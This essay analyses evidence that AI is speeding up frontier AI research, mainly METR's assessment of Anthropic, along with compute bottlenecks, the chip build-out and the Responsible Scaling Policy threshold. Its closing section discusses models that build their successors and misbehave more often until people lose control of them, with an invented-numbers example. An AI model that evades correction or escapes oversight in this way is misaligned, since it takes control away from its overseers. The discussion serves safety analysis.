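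Much of the evidence for faster progress comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with the same pace before and after. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and adding them raised an earlier estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump could still explain part of the gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the points well.

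METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

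*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This includes experiment compute, so METR's view of the near future is closer to Davidson's than to that of the sceptics who expect a lack of chips to stall research.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which outsiders would need to judge how much chips matter. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

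Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

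The AECI scores are also limited because they come from well-specified tasks, and many of the tests are becoming too easy to measure further gains. A company could double its progress on such tasks without doubling its progress on work that is harder to grade.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

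Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of that growth. Doubling the growth would then take four such halves. Training compute still supplies only one, since its growth has not sped up, so better algorithms must supply three, which requires software progress to be three times as fast as before. If software had originally supplied two thirds of the growth, it would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

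Researchers' labour is only one input to software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup.

That uplift is enough only at first. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold, but says it could be substantially more or less.

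Her last step can be checked using the return to research of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, under which efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If software progress doubles in speed, efficiency grows ninefold a year instead, and research effort must at first be twice what it would have been. After a year, efficiency is three times what it would have been, which makes the next improvement three times harder to find, so effort must be six times its old path. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of these multiples, which means fourfold at the start, 12-fold after six months and 36-fold after a year.

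So an uplift of ten is consistent with AI driving the acceleration for several months, and with METR's belief that other factors mattered at first, but not with a full year of progress driven by AI alone. The calculation also casts some doubt on the manufacturing estimate from the dispute over fixed chips, because that estimate's ceiling of 5.7 is slightly below the sixfold increase needed after a year.

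Cotra's figure of ten refers to speed, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Having ten times as many employees would achieve much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for the same idea. A fourfold uplift in this sense means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought at the time that even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

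Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly 12-fold uplift from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. Such self-reports have been unreliable, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, though it covered older models and people outside Anthropic. In July, Kwa (2026), also of METR, analyzed Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

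METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model over another, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger. It would take four gains of this size to reach a tenfold speed-up. But cutting a script's running time is an easily checked task, the kind AI agents do best.

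### More chips for faster researchers

Cotra's calculation keeps experiment compute on its old trend. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of capability and efficiency appeared in October, argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a sensible company would buy more than that. Once AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. Tadepalli attributes part of the acceleration to this additional compute.

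Tadepalli, who says "R&D compute" for the compute that tests ideas, borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles researchers' productivity and each extra chip costs the same as the last, the company gains by adding compute until that has doubled too. Together, these changes multiply the pace of progress by 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. The productivity gain alone would have multiplied it by 1.46, and the extra chips alone by 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent.

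Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent. AI's share of the whole acceleration is then 0.55 × 80, or 44 percent, and experiment compute's share is 0.45 × 80, or 36 percent. The remaining 20 percent is the part METR thought was not due to AI.

METR may have been answering a different question. If the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, then neither gain would have happened without AI, and it is reasonable to credit AI with both, as Tadepalli suggests METR did. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to slow the process down, because a limit on experiment compute would remove the chips' share of the gain even if the AI systems stayed as good as they are. For this reason, Tadepalli favours rules that restrict such compute.

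METR's statement about training compute is consistent with all of this, because training compute can grow at its usual rate while experiment compute grows faster. The finding that experiment compute will not be a significant bottleneck over the next year also fits Tadepalli's argument, since a company that can buy more chips when it needs them will not report a shortage. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes one Anthropic researcher who reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said AI let people try many more experiments at once.

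The assumption most open to challenge is the constant price of chips, as Tadepalli recognises. A company that needs more compute quickly must outbid others or take chips away from training runs and paying customers, and each further step costs more than the last. The formula shows what this does to the result. If the cost of an additional unit rises by a fixed factor with each doubling of compute, a company that maximises its profit buys less, and AI's share goes up:

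| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling | Growth in experiment compute when labour becomes 4 times as productive | AI's share of the gain from AI and compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times | 2.8 times | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |

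The last row matches a figure in Tadepalli's post. The marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI alone to account for METR's 80 percent and extra compute for the remaining 20 percent. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely. He adds that if labour and compute are complements, as the researcher's remark about bottlenecks suggests, AI's share stays below 75 percent even if the cost rises fourfold.

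But the table also shows that the post's opening claim, that AI accounts for less than half, is much more fragile than the claim that compute matters. If marginal cost rises by only 15 percent with each doubling, AI's share returns to half, and a steeper rise seems likely for a company trying to grow faster than it had planned. Compute's share shrinks more slowly and is still 16 percent of the acceleration in the last row.

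Slow reallocation of compute has the same effect as rising prices. According to the summary, AI would deserve 80 percent of the credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, because he expects leading companies to reconsider their use of compute every month. But AI's share would stay below half only if Anthropic had made nearly three quarters of the adjustment.

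Anthropic could not have achieved this just by reassigning the chips it already had. Less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, so diverting all of those chips to research and development would have increased its non-customer compute by less than half. The company would have had to buy or rent more chips, and it had fast-growing revenue to pay for them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put that growth at about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI. But new chips take time to obtain, and Anthropic has published nothing that would show whether its experiment compute rose above its earlier trend.

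The exponents matter less than they might seem to. Giving labour an exponent of 0.9 would bring AI's share to 72 percent, near METR's figure. But companies that spend efficiently divide their research budgets in proportion to the exponents, and by Epoch AI's estimates, AI companies spend less on staff than on research and development compute. This would put labour's exponent below 0.55 and AI's share below 44 percent. The argument relies on the same doubtful assumption of efficient spending as Whitfill and Wu's estimate.

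Tadepalli's version also makes the acceleration easier to reconcile with reports of modest uplift. If experiment compute rises in step with labour, doubling software progress takes an uplift of 2 at the start, 3.5 after six months and 6 after a year, compared with 4, 12 and 36 if compute stays on its old trend. Someone who believes that Anthropic's staff are perhaps four times as productive could then accept METR's estimate of the speed-up, but would have to conclude that the company has also been buying a lot more experiment compute.

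Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's November report on its own research as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July, and code output per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a clear gain as well.

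A shortage of compute would keep the number of experiments flat, since more code and more ideas would have to share the same chips. But the number could also be flat because researchers were running larger experiments, or choosing them better and needing fewer. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how much compute each experiment used. The comparison between the companies is also rough, since METR's estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

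### A delayed gain from reasoning training

Perhaps neither AI researchers nor extra experiments were the main cause. After METR's assessment came out, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist pointed to an earlier acceleration (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering, appeared around the same time.

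The change in 2024 occurred at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope suddenly doubled, much as OpenAI's had, with a roughly straight line before and after. Anthropic's change is visible in Epoch AI's public index, without Anthropic's version of the index or any internal models.

Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI systems doing research, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. If each company's rate of progress doubled once, nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If AI research assistance had added a second doubling, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

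This would also explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. If OpenAI had already sped up by the start of 2025, its faster progress falls in METR's comparison period, which makes the recent change look smaller. Neither of METR's two explanations for the gap involves such a delay.

METR partly agrees about the beginning of the acceleration, since it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, but it claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later. Anthropic redacted the evidence for that claim, so nostalgebraist's question has no public answer. The persistence of the faster pace doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI's gain from reasoning training also lasted, according to nostalgebraist, and progress continued at a steady rate after the trend changed.

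Anthropic gave METR separate data on training compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress. This counts against the simplest version of the alternative explanation, that Anthropic just used much more compute for training. It doesn't rule out that the total grew as before while a larger share went to reinforcement learning, where each extra chip may have added more capability.

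Model size is a related possible explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic's training compute may have been above its trend for that model, which according to leaked information belongs to a new class larger than Opus. The jump would then be temporary, and progress would return to a slower pace with later models. A purely temporary jump is less likely given METR's data, which show that the internal models continued to improve quickly after Mythos Preview.

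A similar argument arose over OpenAI later in November, when METR analysed a sudden improvement in the company's pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks delayed human work can explain most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a model codenamed Spud combined two years of research around March 2026. The company could then apply a backlog of ideas and unused compute in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have considered it before attributing the improvement to AI.

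If the alternative explanations are right, progress should stop getting faster, and may slow down, once Anthropic has the full benefit of reasoning training or OpenAI has worked through its backlog. If AI researchers are responsible, each better model should help produce the next one sooner. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish this feedback loop from a one-time increase to a new steady rate.

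### Anthropic's own threshold

The cause of the speed-up matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will handle risks from more capable models. The policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

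Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR used figures from this version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

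METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, saying in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

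By early November, Anthropic had changed its position, saying in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, Cotra concluded that the company had already met it. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is close to two, and its guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent appears to satisfy the second condition.

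The first condition depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and says one way it could be wrong is if Anthropic's progress in those months was unusually slow. If Anthropic was late to reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, its old rate was easy to exceed, and exceeding it is little evidence that AI is automating research. The policy seems to refer to the fastest sustained rate to guard against this, but that works only if Anthropic had already shown how fast it could progress without much help from AI.

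The wording of the second condition leaves room for both sides. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, then using shares of the logarithm, METR's 80 percent would mean that AI on its own sped progress up about 1.7 times, and Tadepalli's 44 percent would mean about 1.3 times, both short of two. But according to Cotra's summary, the policy requires only that AI automation, as opposed to an acceleration in compute, be a plausible explanation for the doubling, not that AI account for all of it. Chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster fit both descriptions, and it is unclear from the summary which one applies.

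## The build-out of chips, data centres and power

Anthropic could get more chips in 2026 by outbidding other buyers, but the AI industry as a whole can use only the chips that factories produce. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Leading American developers have therefore never had to work with the fixed stock of chips that forecasts of a software-only explosion assume.

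That average includes an unusual surge. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the capacity that chipmakers added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Growth was faster for TPUs, the chips Google designs for its own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

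The stock of computing power can keep growing at the same rate only if production also grows. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If factories then produced the same amount each year, the stock would grow 1.7-fold in 2026 and 1.4-fold in 2027.

### What the growth costs

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for that year, 1.8 times the 2025 figure. Computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Together, the increases in spending and in computation per dollar would make new capacity grow about 2.4-fold a year, close to the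 2.5-fold that Epoch AI observed. The comparison is rough because capital projects include buildings and some things unrelated to AI, but it suggests that about two thirds of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from higher spending and a third from better chips.

Spending can't grow like this for long. At the same growth rate, the four companies would spend about $2.4 trillion in 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds that cash, companies have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings, so the pace of the build-out depends on how much AI revenue lenders and investors expect.

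### Memory, packaging and power

Even a company with enough money may have to wait for AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all AI processors. It packages them with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All of these manufacturers rely on specialised equipment, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most complex machines for printing circuits on silicon. Output of AI chips can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers expands.

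Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that processors were therefore a less strict limit, because AI chip designers could outbid the makers of phones and other products for them. They could get little more memory or packaging this way, because almost no other buyers were left. Epoch AI expected processor production to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes and take up a larger share of their output.

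Memory is probably still the tightest limit in late 2026, though the recent evidence is thin. Epoch AI judged it perhaps the most binding constraint as of late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. Micron has also warned that the shortage could last beyond 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. The article also quotes an analyst who said of other parts of the supply chain that "nobody's scaling up". *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from an industry newsletter, describes the main constraint as having shifted from packaging to memory. Nvidia approved three suppliers for its newest memory in June, but early estimates still put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Rubin chips at 60 to 70 percent.

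Power could become the next limit. AI chips do about 40 percent more work per watt each year, but if the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold, each year's new chips still need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's. By late 2025, AI data centres already had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Chips delivered before there is power to run them have to sit in warehouses. New chip plants, large transformers and grid connections can take years to complete.

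Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), was that every tenfold increase in a company's compute stock adds about a year to the lead time, because a small order can come from existing production while a very large one may need new plants first. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

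The rule applies to a company's whole stock, so training runs could keep growing faster for a while if they took a larger share of it. Growth at the largest sites also showed no obvious slowdown by mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the growth in the world's new capacity.

### Revenue that buys chips

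A more capable model attracts more customers, and their payments fund chips for training the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in one of their models because it could relieve a shortage of compute. They warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the loop.

Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. The company's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

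Some of that growth comes at the expense of other buyers. Suppose a company holds a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold. It would own the entire stock in about five years, so its growth would have to slow to the world's rate well before then. Prices would probably rise along the way. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, user nl describes rising rental prices even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which are almost two generations old. This is anecdotal, but if it is typical, it counts against the constant chip price in Tadepalli's calculation, and AI would deserve more of the credit for Anthropic's acceleration than he gives it.

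Counting operations understates how well new chips run AI agents, because an agent's speed also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents that the industry could run as researchers may therefore be growing faster than the number of experiments it could run, even without better algorithms. If researchers and experiments are complements, part of the gain in researchers will be wasted.

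### AI that improves chips and factories

AI systems could also speed up the build-out directly by designing better chips. If they doubled the pace of hardware improvement, computation per dollar would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. With spending growing 1.8-fold a year, new capacity would then grow about 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. The better chips would soon make up most of the stock, since so much of it is new. But AI systems would still have to wait for TSMC to manufacture each design. Chips have also become faster by calculating with less precise numbers, and that source of gains is nearly exhausted because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

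Building more factories, power plants and robots takes longer still. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that feedback loops that depend on this construction may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. The organisation, which gives career advice on global problems, still thinks the case for an acceleration is more robust than most people realise.

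Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth may cause it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), models an economy with technological loops, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The paper assumes that ideas get harder to find in every sector. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh these diminishing returns.

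An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software lowers software's growth rate by 0.2 percent, because the easy gains have gone, but raises hardware's by 0.3 percent. A 1 percent improvement in hardware lowers hardware's growth rate by 0.6 percent and raises software's by 0.5 percent. Each field would slow down on its own, but together they speed up because the product of the two helpful effects (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15) is larger than the product of the two drags (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). If hardware raised software's growth rate by only 0.3 percent, the first product would be 0.09 and both fields would slow down.

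In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. In such models, a singularity is the point at which growth becomes infinite. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the simulation leaves out.

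The result requires strikingly little automation in the other sectors. A sceptic about software-only explosions could accept it, because it doesn't assume a fixed stock of chips. But the simulation, which Davidson and colleagues describe as simple, starts from full automation of software research. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly automation reaches physical work such as building plants and installing equipment, where AI has had less effect than in programming.

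### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

The build-out could also slow down. Besides money and lead times, another constraint is how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI found that leading runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further won't be worthwhile. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so companies will need to use more chips at once to maintain that growth.

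Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to AI's abilities. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the forecast among its smaller projects, because one of the three worked at METR. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, with two equations:

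time horizon = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × K^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and K is experiment compute. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. Labour does not appear in the model, which is the extreme form of the sceptics' view and rules out a software-only explosion by assumption.

When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. The growth of both parts of effective compute, A and T, then depends on how fast the company adds chips. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this implies that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would take twice as long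 to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one step of this argument, the link between training compute and ability, on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, and a single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation. This supports the link, but the comparison can't show whether finding better algorithms depends on experiments alone, which is the disputed assumption.

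One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's projections up to 2030, as reported in the press. In these projections, compute growth follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If it had to succeed 80 percent of the time, it would reach them seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longest for the hardest goals because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

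Changing the assumptions can make the delay much longer but only slightly shorter. The largest models fell a little below the straight line, and if returns to compute do decline, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still slow growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent. But this version does not let research labour grow as AI systems improve, so it leaves out the effect of those systems joining the research.

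Progress has since been faster than either line in the forecast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. On the old trend of one doubling every seven months, models would have reached week-long tasks around 2028. The comparison is not exact, because METR has added longer tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

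If the time horizon were proportional to compute, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require OpenAI's compute to grow about tenfold a year. Its spending is growing threefold a year, and because computation is getting cheaper, its compute is growing about fourfold. Something the model leaves out must have contributed, perhaps AI systems doing research or a delayed one-time gain from reasoning training, like the one nostalgebraist suspects at Anthropic. After a one-time gain, the time horizon would still grow with compute as before, but from a higher starting point, so a slowdown in compute could still cause long delays. If AI systems doing research are the cause, the forecast greatly exaggerates those delays.

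### Weeks for software, years for factories

In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling of software efficiency took a month. Chip output takes nine months to double at the recent pace, computation per dollar takes two and a half years to double, and new plants take years to build. During the first months of automated research, a company would therefore have to rely largely on chips it already owned or had ordered. Treating its stock of chips as fixed is a fair approximation for those months, but a poor one over two or three years.

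The constant-elasticity formula from the dispute over fixed chips shows how much the difference matters. Its ceiling on the pace of software progress rises in proportion to compute. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and research labour is unlimited, the ceilings relative to today's pace are:

| Years from the start | Stock of chips | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
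| 0 | 1 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 14 | 80 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 35 | 200 |
| 3 | 16 | 88 | 500 |

Even with the manufacturing figure of −0.4, two years of chip growth would raise the ceiling above where Davidson thinks bottlenecks would set it at the start. Actual progress would be slower than the ceiling allows, because labour is never unlimited and improvements get harder to find.

If only near-frontier experiments count and training runs grow as fast as the stock of chips, the table doesn't apply, and the ceiling stays at 5.7 or 32. A company could avoid this by growing its training runs more slowly and using the new chips for experiments, but its next models would then gain less from additional training compute.

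## Whether compute or control is the main safety concern

A laboratory that had reached one of these ceilings could still be dangerous, because the ceilings limit only how fast its software improves. They don't affect whether people can correct, restrict or stop the AI systems doing the research.

Anthropic's essay of 4 June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, discusses both compute and control. Some readers concluded that the supply of chips will determine how far AI can improve itself, while others thought that developers should worry mainly about losing control, however many chips there are.

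### Three futures

In the first future that Anthropic describes, the trend towards automated research stalls. More compute and data might not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher, or progress could be held back by chip production, electricity grids or the connections between chips. Anthropic considers this future unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures had begun to level off. A stall would give governments the most time to adapt, but existing systems would remain. One of them, Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in a few weeks, faster than developers could repair them.

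In the second future, AI systems do most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the results. Anthropic thought in June that the industry was probably heading this way. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Human attention would often be the limit, and Anthropic's staff already had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue.

In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems find ways to use less of it. People mostly check the work. Anthropic is least certain here about alignment, or making a system pursue what people intend. Today's models occasionally misbehave, and if they build their successors, the misbehaviour could keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The company also says that well-aligned models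 might solve the problem or decide to halt development themselves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and that each generation doubles the rate. After ten generations, the rate is about one in ten. Suppose also that people can halve the rate with three months of work. If a new generation arrives every three months, the rate stays constant. If one arrives every month, the rate still grows about 1.6-fold per generation and reaches one in 100 after ten months. A chip shortage that slowed new generations would therefore help, but only if people could find the misbehaviour. Anthropic warns that people may not be able to build the tools to find it.

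AI systems may also help with safety research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in alignment research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 worth of compute. That is little for an AI company, so a chip shortage might not hold back this kind of safety research. But the result did not clearly hold for full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

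### Critics who doubted the premise

Several early critics denied that self-improvement had begun in any important sense. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay a "bait and switch" because it showed people using AI to write code faster rather than a system improving itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the evidence showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap". He also doubted that Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days before, wanted to slow down.

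These objections were stronger in June than they are now, because METR has since found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. Salvaggio (2026) is still sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written after METR's assessment. He argues that training with automatically checkable answers explains much of the recent progress, and that being good at such tasks doesn't make a system good at choosing what to try next. He describes a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a 2026 conference. The same researchers then graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but didn't abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

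If that weakness lasts, the supply of chips will matter little to self-improvement, because extra copies of a model will repeat each other's mistakes. This outcome is close to Anthropic's first future. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test that gives this view some support. Six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But people can lose control of a system even if it is a poor researcher, so Salvaggio's argument is stronger against fast self-improvement than against the worry about control.

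### Why compute might come first

Luke James drew the opposite lesson from the essay in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, where one of his headings is "No compute means no runaway AI". He thinks Anthropic gave too little prominence to its most important point, which is that physical supply will limit the loop before anyone loses control of it. He thinks this limit is unlikely to lift suddenly, because memory is sold out for the year and large electrical transformers take three to five years to arrive. However, he calls the wider question unsettled and cites both Davidson and Epoch AI.

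The basic argument is that a program can't calculate without hardware, so however good its design becomes, the number of copies and the size of its next training run depend on the chips people let it use. A limit on chips also works without anyone understanding what the system is trying to do, which is a considerable advantage given how unsure Anthropic is about alignment.

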